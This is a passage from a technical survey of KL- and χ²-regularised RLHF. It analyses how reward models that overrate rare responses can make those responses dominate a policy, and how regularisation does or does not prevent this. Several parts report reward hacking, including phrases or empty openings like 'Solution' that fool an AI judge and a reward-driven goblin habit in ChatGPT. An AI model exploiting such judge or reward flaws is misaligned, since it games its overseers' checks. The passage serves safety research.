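| 1 nat | 9.5% |
| 10 nats | 76% |

A cap of 1 nat therefore lets the response become almost 100,000 times as common. Starting from a rarer response again makes little difference, since one that begins at 10⁻¹² can still reach 4.3% under the same cap. Even a cap of about a millionth of a nat, just enough to remove a correctly scored one-in-a-million response, would let an equally rare overrated one become 2.7 times as common.

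Developers usually average the divergence over prompts, which allows larger changes on any one prompt. If a prompt makes up 1% of the traffic and the policy matches the reference on all others, an average cap of 0.1 nats allows 10 nats on that prompt. The probability of an overrated response to it could then rise from one in a million to 76%, while the reported divergence stayed at 0.1 nats.

### Whether training reaches the harmful optimum

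A training run may stop long before it reaches this optimum, since the model has to sample an overrated response before the algorithm can reward it directly. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes experiments on phrases that fool an AI judge into accepting an answer. The researchers taught the model to produce a family of such phrases about 4% of the time, so that each training step would contain about one rewarded example. If the model produced them one time in a million, a training step with the same number of samples would almost never contain one.

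Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that rarity delays takeover even without sampling noise. They study policy gradient, the usual family of algorithms for this training, with exact gradients, a single prompt, a simple softmax policy and no KL penalty. In that setting a response's direct effect on learning is proportional to its current probability. They compare training on the true reward with training on a reward that is wrong only for a set of unlikely responses. The two resulting policies stay within ε of each other up to time T if the set's initial probability is at most

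2ε / ( D · exp(10B²T) )

where D is the largest reward error and B bounds the size of the features that represent each response. Time here is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

Because of the exponential, this guarantee covers only short training. With ε = 0.01 and both D and B equal to 1, it ensures that a one-in-a-million error is harmless only up to a training time of about 1. The actual delay can be much longer. For example, with only two responses and unrelated features, the overrated response becomes common after a training time of roughly 500,000.

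The delay can also be much shorter if the responses' features are related, because rewarding one response then raises the probability of similar ones. A harmful response that resembles common, well-scored ones can therefore become more likely before the model has ever produced it.

Li and colleagues measured how shared parameters change the effect of scoring mistakes. They trained a small network on 64 multiplication problems, without a KL penalty, and had the checker accept one wrong answer to each problem. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, the share fell to 2.5%, because training on the problems where that answer was rejected lowered its probability on every problem. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share averaged 16% over ten runs, though the runs varied widely. With the learning rate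 tripled, it rose by 60 percentage points during training.

An isolated mistake may therefore do less damage in a real network than the formula for the optimum suggests, and a mistake that recurs across prompts may do more. The direction of the effect also depended on the learning rate, and at the highest rates training amplified even isolated mistakes. The experiment used two-digit answers to multiplication problems, which are very different from harmful text, so it gives reasons to expect both effects in a language model but doesn't show how large they would be.

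OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in deployed models. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. In an audit, the reward scored such answers higher than others to the same problem in 76.2% of datasets. No failed evaluation or spike in a training metric revealed the habit. Staff measured it only after users complained about the model's manner, and by then the use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1.

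The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. During training, the habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion as with it, even though the reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI believes that reusing the model's own outputs as training data reinforced the habit further.

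Repeated training of this kind can weaken the protection that a large β gives. If each round takes the previous model as its reference, three rounds at β = 0.2 have the same optimum as one round at 0.067. A one-in-a-million response with a margin of 1 would then reach a probability of 77%, compared with 0.015% after one round at β = 0.2. OpenAI doesn't report a regularisation weight, so its account can't be used to test the formula.

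Failures are much easier to notice when they are widespread. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a run that collapsed into empty openings such as "Solution", which the AI judge accepted as correct answers. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. If a bad response took over on only a few rare prompts, average response length and KL divergence would show no such change.

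### Correcting the score

In ordinary RLHF, where the reward model overrates some responses, a stronger KL penalty can improve results. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the learned reward but improved the model's win rate. Lowering the ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. The odds formula suggests that this is because a ceiling limits the margin g. If the ceiling equals the score of the acceptable responses, an overrated response can only tie with them, so it never dominates.

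A pessimistic reward model goes further by giving doubtful responses low scores. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared policies trained with and without a KL penalty. The penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary reward model, but the policy trained with the pessimistic one did better without it, which suggests that the penalty was ruling out good responses along with bad ones. These results concern average quality, and neither experiment measured events as rare as one in a million.

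Moving a score in the right direction requires knowing which responses are harmful. Moya and colleagues prove that a method which uses only the checker's verdicts can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct responses. The result also covers regularisation, because the penalty depends on how far the policy has moved, not on which responses are correct. They get round this limit with audits, in which someone establishes whether an accepted response is correct, and use the results to correct the training.

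If training has amplified a rare error, auditors need far fewer samples to find it in the trained model's outputs than in the reference policy's. Finding a one-in-a-million response with 95% probability takes about three million samples from the reference policy. If training has raised the response's probability to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, as the formula gives at β = 0.2, about 20,000 samples from the trained model are enough. At β = 0.1, about 140 samples are enough.

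## How do the guarantees depend on the weight and the number of states and actions?

The KL penalty lowers the expected reward even when the reward model is correct on every response, because it holds the policy close to the reference. This loss is at most proportional to the weight β, and the proof takes two lines. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, give it for penalties in general. Let μ be any comparison policy and π\* the KL-regularised optimum. Since π\* maximises the regularised objective and a KL divergence is never negative,

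E_μ[r] − β · KL(μ ‖ π₀) ≤ E_π\*[r] − β · KL(π\* ‖ π₀) ≤ E_π\*[r]

and rearranging gives

E_μ[r] − E_π\*[r] ≤ β · KL(μ ‖ π₀)

The left side is the regret of π\* against μ. If μ always gives the best response a\*, its divergence from the reference policy π₀ is log(1/π₀(a\*)), so the regret is at most β · log(1/π₀(a\*)). If π₀ makes K responses equally likely, this bound is β · log K. The bound doesn't depend on the number of prompts, because the objective averages over them.

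Removing a rare harm requires much less divergence from the reference policy than finding the best of many responses. If there are only two scores, the filtered model (the reference policy with its harmful responses removed) is also optimal, and its divergence is only −log(1 − p). The regret is then qΔ, where q is the remaining probability of harm, so q is at most about βp/Δ regardless of the number of responses.

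This bound is valid but loose. When p = 0.001, β = 0.1 and Δ = 1, it gives 10⁻⁴, while the exact value is 4.5 × 10⁻⁸. Müller and Cayci prove that the regret shrinks exponentially in 1/β, and their lower bound matches their upper bound up to a power of 1/β.

### Coverage

Fitting a reward model to data adds a second source of error, which depends on how often the data contain the responses that the trained policy gives. This is measured by the coverage coefficient C, a policy's average probability ratio to the reference policy. For a policy that always gives one response y, C is 1/π₀(y). Among K responses, at least one has a reference probability of 1/K or less, so some policy has a C of at least K. That response appears about n/K times or fewer in n samples, so the error in its estimated score is at least roughly √(K/n).

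The number of responses therefore enters the first cost through its logarithm and the second through its square root, and the data needed for a given accuracy grow in direct proportion to it. Take a million equally likely responses, of which one has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. With the correct reward, the optimum has these values:

| Weight β | Bound on regret, β · log K | Actual regret | Coverage coefficient C |
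|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.76 | 0.9999 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.98 | 465 |
| 0.0724 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 250,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.002 | 996,000 |

Regret can't exceed 1 here, so the bound is informative only when β is below 1/log K, or 0.0724. This is also the threshold below which an overrated one-in-a-million response with a margin of 1 takes over the output. A weight low enough for training to find the single best response therefore also lets one overrated response dominate.

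The filtered model, by contrast, has a coverage coefficient of 1/(1 − p), or 1.001 when p is one in a thousand, so the data cover it almost perfectly for any K. Poor coverage hinders the removal of rare harm only if training can drift towards another policy that the data cover badly.

### A guarantee from preference data

Huang and colleagues prove a bound on regret that includes both costs. It applies to their own variant of DPO, which adds a second penalty, the χ² divergence, to the KL term. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the regret against any comparison policy μ is at most

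V · e^(2R) · √(C · L / n) + β · C + V² · e^(4R) · L / (βn)

Here C is the coverage coefficient of μ, n is the number of comparisons, and rewards lie between 0 and R. L is log(|Π|/δ), where |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and V limits how far apart the scores implied by any of those policies can be.

The first term is the sampling error on μ's own responses, which would remain even if the learner made no mistakes. The second is the loss due to the penalty, as in the two-line proof but with C in place of KL. The third is the loss due to overoptimisation, which grows as β falls because the policy then follows the estimated scores further from the data.

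The proof's main achievement is that the third term doesn't contain the coverage of the trained policy. If the average scoring error under the reference policy is ε, the error under a trained policy with coverage C′ can be as large as ε√C′. The χ² penalty subtracts about βC′ from that policy's objective, and ε√C′ − βC′ is at most ε²/(4β) for any C′.

A KL penalty can't do the same. For a policy that always gives one response, KL is log C′, and ε√C′ − β · log C′ grows without limit as C′ increases. Guarantees for plain RLHF and DPO therefore depend on all-policy coverage, the worst coverage of any policy the learner might choose. Huang and colleagues need only single-policy coverage, meaning that the data cover the comparison policy well.

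The second and third terms pull β in opposite directions. Their sum is smallest at

β = V · e^(2R) · √( L / (nC) )

and all three terms are then of similar size. The best β falls as 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data justifies a weight ten times lower. It also depends on C, which varies with the comparison policy. A developer who sets C to 1 in this formula gets a guarantee against every comparison policy at once, but the regret then grows with C instead of √C. For a policy class built from a set of candidate reward functions, the authors prove that some β achieves the better rate against all comparison policies, and they say that it is unclear how to find it from data.

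The theorem requires that the preference data come from the reference policy and that the set of candidate policies include the exact optimum of the regularised objective. It also requires that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another is 1/(1 + exp(−difference)), where the difference is the first response's reward minus the second's.

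The factor e^(2R) comes from that last condition, because comparisons give little information about the size of a large gap. The factor is about 7 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 5. Since n grows with the square of this factor, R = 5 requires about nine million times as many comparisons as R = 1.

If preferences don't follow any reward function, single-policy coverage is no longer enough to guarantee a small error. Huang and colleagues instead seek a policy that no other policy beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. They construct two problems in which the data cover such a policy well, with a coverage coefficient of at most 2. Every algorithm has an error of at least 1/8 on at least one of these problems, however much data it has.

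### What a regret bound implies about rare harm

If the comparison policy is truly optimal, a bound on regret is also a bound on harm. Every harmful response loses at least Δ against it, so

q ≤ regret / Δ

With Δ = 1, certifying a probability of one in a million requires a regret below 10⁻⁶. If regret falls as √(C · L / n), then n must be at least 10¹² · C · L, ignoring the factors that depend on V and R. If each of the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reports rated one pair of responses a week, collecting 10¹² comparisons would take about 16 years. Including the factors for R = 1 and V = 2 multiplies both the number of comparisons and the time by about 220.

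The requirement is much larger for a neural network because L is larger. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has at most 2 to the power of 16 billion settings, and the logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. Counting policies this way gives n of order 10²². Such a bound can therefore certify little about a large model, though 10²² is not an estimate of how much data training needs.

Leaving a one-in-a-thousand harm in place adds only 0.001 to the regret when the gap is 1, so a regret bound above 0.001 can hold even if none of the harm is removed.

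Even zero regret against a suboptimal comparison policy places no useful limit on harm. Suppose harmful, ordinary and excellent responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the comparison policy always gives an ordinary one. A policy that is harmful 30% of the time, excellent 30% of the time and ordinary otherwise has the same expected reward of 1, because its excellent responses make up for the harmful ones. The same problem affects the filtered model when there are more than two scores. The data cover it well, but it is no longer optimal, so low regret against it doesn't rule out harm.

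Regret is also an average over prompts, so the bound is weaker for any single prompt. If a prompt makes up one in a million of those users send, certifying that at most one in a million responses to it is harmful would require a regret of 10⁻¹². If regret falls with more data at the same rate as before, that would require about 10²⁴ comparisons.

### Guarantees about the regularised objective

Several papers prove faster rates by measuring success on the regularised objective instead of the true reward. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, study S prompts with A possible responses each. Raters give noisy numerical scores to n responses from the reference policy, and nothing learned about one response carries over to another. The shortfall from the best regularised value is, up to logarithmic factors,

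S · A · C / (βn) when β is above √(SAC/n)

√(SAC/n) when β is below it

where C is now the largest ratio between the optimal policy's probability and the reference policy's. They also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, at any weight.

The shortfall is therefore proportional to the product of the number of prompts, S, and the number of responses, A. This makes the guarantee useless for text unless the model generalises, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ responses of ten tokens. Bounds for models that do generalise replace SA with a measure of how many reward functions the learner has to tell apart.

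According to *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025), good coverage of the optimal policy is necessary and sufficient for the faster rate. With rewards between 0 and 1, that coverage coefficient is at most exp(1/β), because the KL-regularised optimum can't move further than that from the reference. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses the same limit to show that a learner can use its estimated scores without adjustment and still achieve the faster rate. However, that guarantee is much weaker at low weights because, as Ji and colleagues point out, it contains an extra factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

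A larger β strengthens all of these guarantees but leaves more harm in the optimum, because it moves the optimum towards the reference policy, which the learner already has. Liu (2026) proves in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that, with rewards of at most 1 per step, the untrained reference policy falls short of the regularised optimum by at most H³/(8β), where H is the effective number of steps in a task. If β is large enough, a learner can therefore meet the guarantee by returning the reference policy unchanged, which requires no data and removes no harm.

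At a low β, the faster rate helps with rare harm. In the earlier example, p is one in a thousand, Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, so the optimum gives a harmful response with probability 4.5 × 10⁻⁸. The shortfall of any policy equals β times its KL divergence from the optimum, and a policy that is harmful once in a million times has a divergence of at least 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. A shortfall below 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ therefore rules out a harm probability above one in a million. C is close to 1 here, so the first formula gives n of about 47 million times S · A, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a single prompt with 1,000 responses, that is about 5 × 10¹⁰ ratings, which is far below 10¹² for each unit of C · L but still impractical.

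### Bounding the error on each response

Regret adds up errors over all responses, and the contribution of a rare one gets lost in the total. A limit on the scoring error of each response is far more useful here. If every learned score is within e of the true reward, the odds formula gives

q / (1 − q) ≤ [ p / (1 − p) ] · exp( −(Δ − 2e)/β )

KL-PCB, the algorithm that Ji and colleagues analyse, needs accurate scores only for acceptable responses. It scores each response by its average rating minus a penalty of √(4 · log(2SA/δ) / N), where N is the number of ratings for that response. A response without ratings gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, no response scores above its true reward, so the algorithm can't overrate a harmful response that has no ratings.

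Suppose one prompt has 1,000 possible responses, and δ is 1%. A response with 20,000 ratings has a penalty of about 0.05, so its score is at most 0.1 too low. If acceptable responses with that many ratings make up half of the reference policy's output, the harm probability at β = 0.1 is at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. If that half consists of ten responses, each with a reference probability of 5%, getting 20,000 ratings for each takes about 400,000 ratings of responses sampled from the reference policy.

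The example works because the same few responses recur thousands of times. Two people asking a chatbot the same question rarely get exactly the same text, so N would almost always be 0 or 1 and the penalties would be much larger than the scores. A reward model for text has to generalise from similar responses, and the guarantee would then require a limit on its error for each response, not just the average accuracy that ordinary tests measure.

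The optimisation needs a similar limit on each response, since a policy that nearly maximises the objective can still have far more harm than the optimum. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, prove such a limit for an algorithm that can adjust every probability separately and evaluates each policy exactly. Entropy regularisation is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. In the single-step case, the largest error in any log-probability after t updates is at most

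2 · (1 − βη)^t

times its initial value, where η is the learning rate. Because the error is in the logarithm, this controls the probability of a rare response as tightly as that of a common one.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a uniform starting policy, the initial error is at most 1/β. At β = 0.1 and a learning rate of η = 0.1, about 335 updates bring every probability within a factor of two of its optimal value. At β = 0.01 and the same learning rate, this takes about 5,700 updates. The result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary RLHF, where the algorithm learns about a response by sampling it and the network's parameters affect many responses at once.

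### Harm over many steps

A language model chooses one token at a time, and an agent takes one action at a time. The state is then everything that has happened so far. In each state, the regularised optimum is again an exponential tilt of the reference policy:

π\*(a|s) = π₀(a|s) · exp( [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / β )

Q(s, a), the regularised action value, is the expected future reward minus β times the expected future KL divergence, if the model takes action a in state s and follows the optimum afterwards. V(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

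Suppose a task has T steps, each with K harmful actions, and the reference policy is uniform. If every harmful action has a Q at least Δ below that of some acceptable action, its probability is at most exp(−Δ/β). Adding over actions and steps, the chance of any harmful action during the task is at most T · K · exp(−Δ/β). It is below a tolerance τ if

β ≤ Δ / log(TK/τ)

For 1,000 steps, 50,000 harmful actions and a tolerance of one in a million, β must be at most about 0.032Δ. For a single step the limit is 0.041Δ, so a thousandfold increase in length lowers it by only about a fifth. These limits assume a uniform reference policy, which is pessimistic. If the reference policy takes a harmful action once in a thousand steps and all acceptable actions have the same value, the 1,000-step limit rises to about 0.072Δ.

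General bounds on regret lead to much lower weights. Cen and colleagues show that, with A actions in each state, regularisation with weight β lowers expected reward by at most β · H · log A, regardless of the number of states. To reach an accuracy of ε, they choose β = ε / (4H · log A). With H = 1,000, A = 50,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, β is 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹, less than a billionth of 0.032.

The weaker requirement of 0.032Δ can itself depend on β, because Δ is a gap between regularised values. Suppose a chatbot begins an answer with a dangerous opening, which the reference policy retracts one time in ten. A retracted answer earns a reward of 1, an unretracted one earns 0, and a safe opening always leads to a reward of 1. The regularised value of the dangerous opening is then about 1 + β · log(0.1), so its gap is about 2.3β. As β falls, the gap shrinks in proportion, so the opening never becomes more than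 ten times rarer, relative to safe ones, than under the reference policy.

The complete harmful answer does become rare, because at β = 0.1 the model fails to retract a dangerous opening only about 0.04% of the time. A developer who counts the opening itself as harmful has to give it a low reward regardless of what follows.

Müller and Cayci avoid the shifting gap by using unregularised values. Their bound on a harmful action's probability contains exp(−Δ/β) multiplied by a power of 1/β. The exponent of that power is H times the average divergence of the best policy from the reference. With a uniform reference policy, 50,000 actions and 1,000 steps, it can be about 10,800. If Δ = 1, the exponential then outweighs the power only when β is below about 8 × 10⁻⁶.

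If the reference policy takes a harmful action once in a thousand steps and otherwise takes equally good actions, the exponent is about 1. At β = 0.05, the probability of a harmful action in any state is then at most about 10⁻⁷. The numbers of steps and actions affect these bounds mainly through the distance between the reference policy and the best one.

An agent may also be unsure what its actions lead to. Liu assumes that the rewards are known, the results of actions are not, and the learner can try any action in any state. To come within ε of the regularised optimum from every starting state, it needs on the order of

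M · H³ / ( ε · max(ε, β) )

trials, up to logarithmic factors, where M is the number of state-action pairs. A lower bound shows that no method can do better over most of the range of ε. The reference policy's probabilities don't affect the count, because the learner chooses what to try and doesn't have to wait for a rare action to appear.

Covering every starting state is close to the strictest form of safety, a bound on every prompt, but it requires a number of trials proportional to M. The benefit of regularisation also disappears if the developer cares about the unregularised reward. Coming within ε of the best unregularised policy requires a β of about ε/(H · log A), which is below ε, and the number of trials then returns to M · H³/ε².

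The cube of H comes from tasks that return to the same state many times, because a mistake about that state counts at every visit. In Liu's simulations, the error constant grew as H^3.07 when the task had loops, but only as H^2.06 when he unrolled the loops into chains of separate states. A chatbot that only writes text doesn't have this source of error, because the result of appending a token is known.

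### Regularisation as protection against wrong rewards

Some theorists interpret the penalty as a guarantee against errors in the reward. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) proves that planning for the worst reward in a fixed set is equivalent to maximising a regularised objective. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) derives the set of rewards that corresponds to a KL penalty.

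In the single-step case, the regularised objective equals the lowest expected reward that an adversary could cause by subtracting an amount d(y) from the reward of each response, subject to

Σ π₀(y) · exp( d(y)/β ) ≤ 1

The adversary can subtract at most β · log(1/p) from the reward of a response with reference probability p, which is about 1.4 for a one-in-a-million response at β = 0.1. If the reward model's errors satisfy the constraint, the true expected reward is at least the value of the regularised objective. The constraint allows larger errors when β is larger or the response is rarer.

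This guarantee concerns average reward, and the set depends only on β and the reference policy, not on the reward model's actual errors. For errors that break the constraint, the guaranteed reward falls by β times the logarithm of the sum. Suppose acceptable responses have a true and learned reward of 1, and a one-in-a-million harmful response has a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 2. At β = 0.2, the expected true reward is at least 0.9957, so the probability of harm is at most 0.43%. The actual probability, from the odds formula, is 0.015%. At β = 0.1, the upper bound is 62% and the actual probability is 2.2%.

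## Do other regularisers remove rare behaviour that KL leaves?

A KL penalty keeps every response possible because its slope becomes infinite at zero probability. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence has a finite slope there, so the optimum under χ² gives a harmful response exactly zero probability if the reward model scores it far enough below the others. A response that the reward model overrates still becomes more common, but by far less than under KL.

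### The χ² optimum

Huang and colleagues define the χ² divergence as

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = ½ · Σ π₀(y) · ( π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 )²

(Some papers omit the ½, or penalise the coverage coefficient C, which equals 1 + 2χ². Under either convention, a given β is twice as strong as it is here.)

If every response is either harmful or acceptable, the divergence simplifies to (q − p)² / [2p(1 − p)], where p and q are the harmful response's probabilities before and after training. Up to a constant, the objective is then

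J(q) = −qΔ − β · (q − p)² / [2p(1 − p)]

and setting its derivative to zero gives

q = p · [ 1 − (1 − p) · Δ/β ]

The response's optimal probability reaches zero at β = (1 − p)Δ and stays there at any lower weight, where the formula would give a negative number. With p = 0.001 and a reward gap Δ of 1, every β up to 0.999 eliminates the response, whereas a KL penalty at β = 0.999 leaves 37% of its original probability. The condition on β doesn't depend on a tolerance, because the residual probability is zero.

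With any number of different scores, the optimum satisfies

π\*(y)/π₀(y) = max( 0, 1 + (r(y) − c)/β )

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Until some response reaches zero, c is the average reward under the reference policy. A response's probability therefore changes in proportion to its reward, not exponentially, and any response that scores at least β below c disappears.

That includes harmless responses with low scores. In the earlier example of a KL cap, where harmful, ordinary and excellent responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the harmful response disappears once β falls to about 1.1. Ordinary responses also disappear once β falls to 0.1, leaving only excellent ones. A developer who wants to remove the harmful response but keep ordinary ones must choose a β between those two values.

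The threshold also varies between prompts, because p does. Suppose a phrase in the prompt makes the reference policy harmful 90% of the time. With a gap of 1, the harmful response to that prompt disappears only when β is at most 0.1. At β = 0.5 its probability is 72%, compared with 55% under a KL penalty of the same weight. A weight that eliminates a harm on prompts where it is rare can therefore leave it common on a prompt that triggers it.

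For a response that the reward model overrates by g, the sign of the reward term changes:

q = p · [ 1 + (1 − p) · g/β ]

The response becomes at most 1 + g/β times as common. At β = 0.05 and a margin of g = 1, a one-in-a-million response (p = 10⁻⁶) rises to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, whereas under KL it dominates the output. It makes up half of the output only when β falls to about 2pg, which is 2 × 10⁻⁶ here. Rarity gives more protection than it does under KL because this threshold is proportional to p, while the KL threshold depends only on log p.

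Under KL, no single weight could bring both a correctly scored and an overrated harmful response below about three in a million in the example from the section on overrated responses. The first began at one in a thousand, the second at one in 100 million, and each had a margin of 1. A χ² penalty does much better:

| Weight β | Correctly scored response | Overrated response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
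| 0.9 | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.05 | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The best β is just below the reward gap. Even at that weight, the overrated response is about twice as common as before training, and no weight can make it rarer than it was.

An ordinary language model can't reach zero exactly, because its output layer gives every token a positive probability. How close it gets depends on how well training optimises the objective, so imperfect runs under χ² and KL may give similar results even though the two optima are very different. For example, if p is one in a thousand, β is 0.1 and a run falls short of the objective's maximum by one millionth of the reward gap, the harmful response can have a probability of up to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ under χ² and 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ under KL.

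The harmful probability also approaches zero slowly. In the simplest softmax policy, which has one adjustable number for each of the two kinds of response, it falls roughly in inverse proportion to training time, even with exact gradients. Each tenfold reduction therefore takes about ten times as long as the last.

### Putting KL back

Huang and colleagues add a KL term to the χ² penalty because they wanted a method as simple as DPO, which computes the reward implied by a policy from its probability ratios. Under χ² alone, a response with zero probability could have any score below the cut-off, so the policy doesn't determine the reward. The KL term solves this by keeping every probability positive. The resulting algorithm, χPO, replaces the logarithm of the ratio in DPO's formula with the ratio plus its logarithm.

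The optimum then gives the harmful response a nonzero probability again. With p = 0.001, a gap of 1 and β = 0.1 on both terms, that probability is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. This is about 2.7 times what KL alone leaves, because the χ² term also penalises moving away from the reference policy.

The harmful response's remaining probability depends heavily on how much KL the developer adds. Huang and colleagues prove the same regret guarantee for any positive KL weight up to the χ² term's weight, so the guarantee gives no reason to prefer one of these weights to another. With a KL weight one tenth of the χ² weight, that probability falls below 10⁻⁴² in this example.

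The mixed penalty keeps most of the protection against overrating. At β = 0.05, a one-in-a-million response with a margin of 1 becomes about 18 times as common. In the four-response example with 100 comparisons, the learner favours the wrong rare response. With the mixed penalty at β = 0.1, the bad response makes up 2.9% of the output, which is still nearly six times its share under the reference policy. The regret is 0.03, compared with 0.08 for the best KL weight in the earlier table.

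Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset for summarising Reddit posts. They started from a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and used GPT-4o to judge how often the trained model's summaries beat a baseline. The figures below are averages over three runs, with standard errors. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Weight β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
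|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

At the usual setting for DPO, a β of 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO tolerates a poor choice of weight or too much training better than DPO does. This is partly expected, because at the same β χPO has an extra penalty and stays closer to the reference policy. The experiment measured average quality, so it doesn't show whether χPO makes rare bad summaries rarer.

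### When errors have no upper limit

The calculations so far assume a fixed overrating margin. *Catastrophic Goodhart* considers rewards with arbitrarily large errors, and finds that the result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they grow. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

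The proof constructs such a policy by raising the probability of responses with reward above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. These responses then contribute at least c to the average reward, however large t is. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. With a heavy tail, that logarithm can grow more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

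For example, suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, and take c = 10 and t = one million. The policy raises the probability of responses with rewards above t from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. If the probability of a reward above t were exp(−t) instead, raising the probability of such responses to 10⁻⁵ would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

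The new policy is almost identical to the reference policy except on the extreme responses. A harmful response that the reference policy gives once in a thousand times is therefore about as common under the new policy, even though the learned reward is far higher. *Catastrophic Goodhart* extends the result to language models, where each token extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished response. If true utility isn't heavy-tailed, these policies have no more of it than the reference policy.

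The construction shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed reward and a fixed β, the penalised objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. The paper considers it more likely that both the reward and the divergence would grow without limit, and true utility might then grow too. If KL is capped instead, the paper expects little or no gain in utility.

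The learned reward equals the true utility V plus an error X. If V and X are independent and light-tailed (not heavy-tailed), V has no upper limit, and the learned reward is continuously distributed, then the optimum's average true utility grows without limit as β approaches zero.

The result relies heavily on the error X being independent of the utility V. An exponential tilt multiplies a response's probability by exp((V + X)/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). When X is independent of V and these averages are finite, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so the policy treats harmful responses as if the reward model had scored them correctly. An overrated harmful response breaks this assumption because the error is large where the utility is low. According to the paper, independence seems not to hold in practice, and the obvious weaker assumptions are often insufficient.

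Its experiments tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, for heavy tails. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for generated text looked approximately normal, which implies light tails. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

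These results make catastrophic Goodhart less likely for those two models, but they are weak evidence about rare errors, because a sample of 16,000 has only a 1.6% chance of containing a given one-in-a-million response. The researchers therefore also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. They calculated that a policy that copies Llama 99% of the time and otherwise gives the highest-scoring sequence they found would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and a reward gain of 0.02571.

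The printed formula for the gain, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), equals 0.019, which differs from the printed result. That result would follow if the base model's average reward were −0.3329, so the formula is probably missing a minus sign. With either number, the gain is tiny for such a large divergence. The sequence has a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama, so with a margin of 1.9 it would dominate the output only at a β below about 0.0014. A fluent harmful response with the same margin and an initial probability of one in a million would do so once β fell to about 0.14.

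*Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that a bounded reward prevents the failure. Any model with a finite context window already has a bounded reward, because it can produce only finitely many texts, so the bound has to be low to help in practice. Limiting the reward to a range of 1 rules out an unlimited gain at almost no divergence. It doesn't prevent overrating within that range, and a reward margin of 1 was enough for a one-in-a-million response to dominate the output at β = 0.05.

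### Rényi divergence

χ² belongs to a family of divergences that penalise large probability ratios more severely than KL does. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ π₀(y) · ( π(y)/π₀(y) )^α

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it is log(1 + 2χ²), with χ² defined as above. In the heavy-tailed example, where the KL divergence was about 0.0003 nats, the order-2 Rényi divergence is about 18 nats.

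Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive the policy that maximises reward when the Rényi divergence on each prompt may be at most ε. When the cap binds, the optimum is

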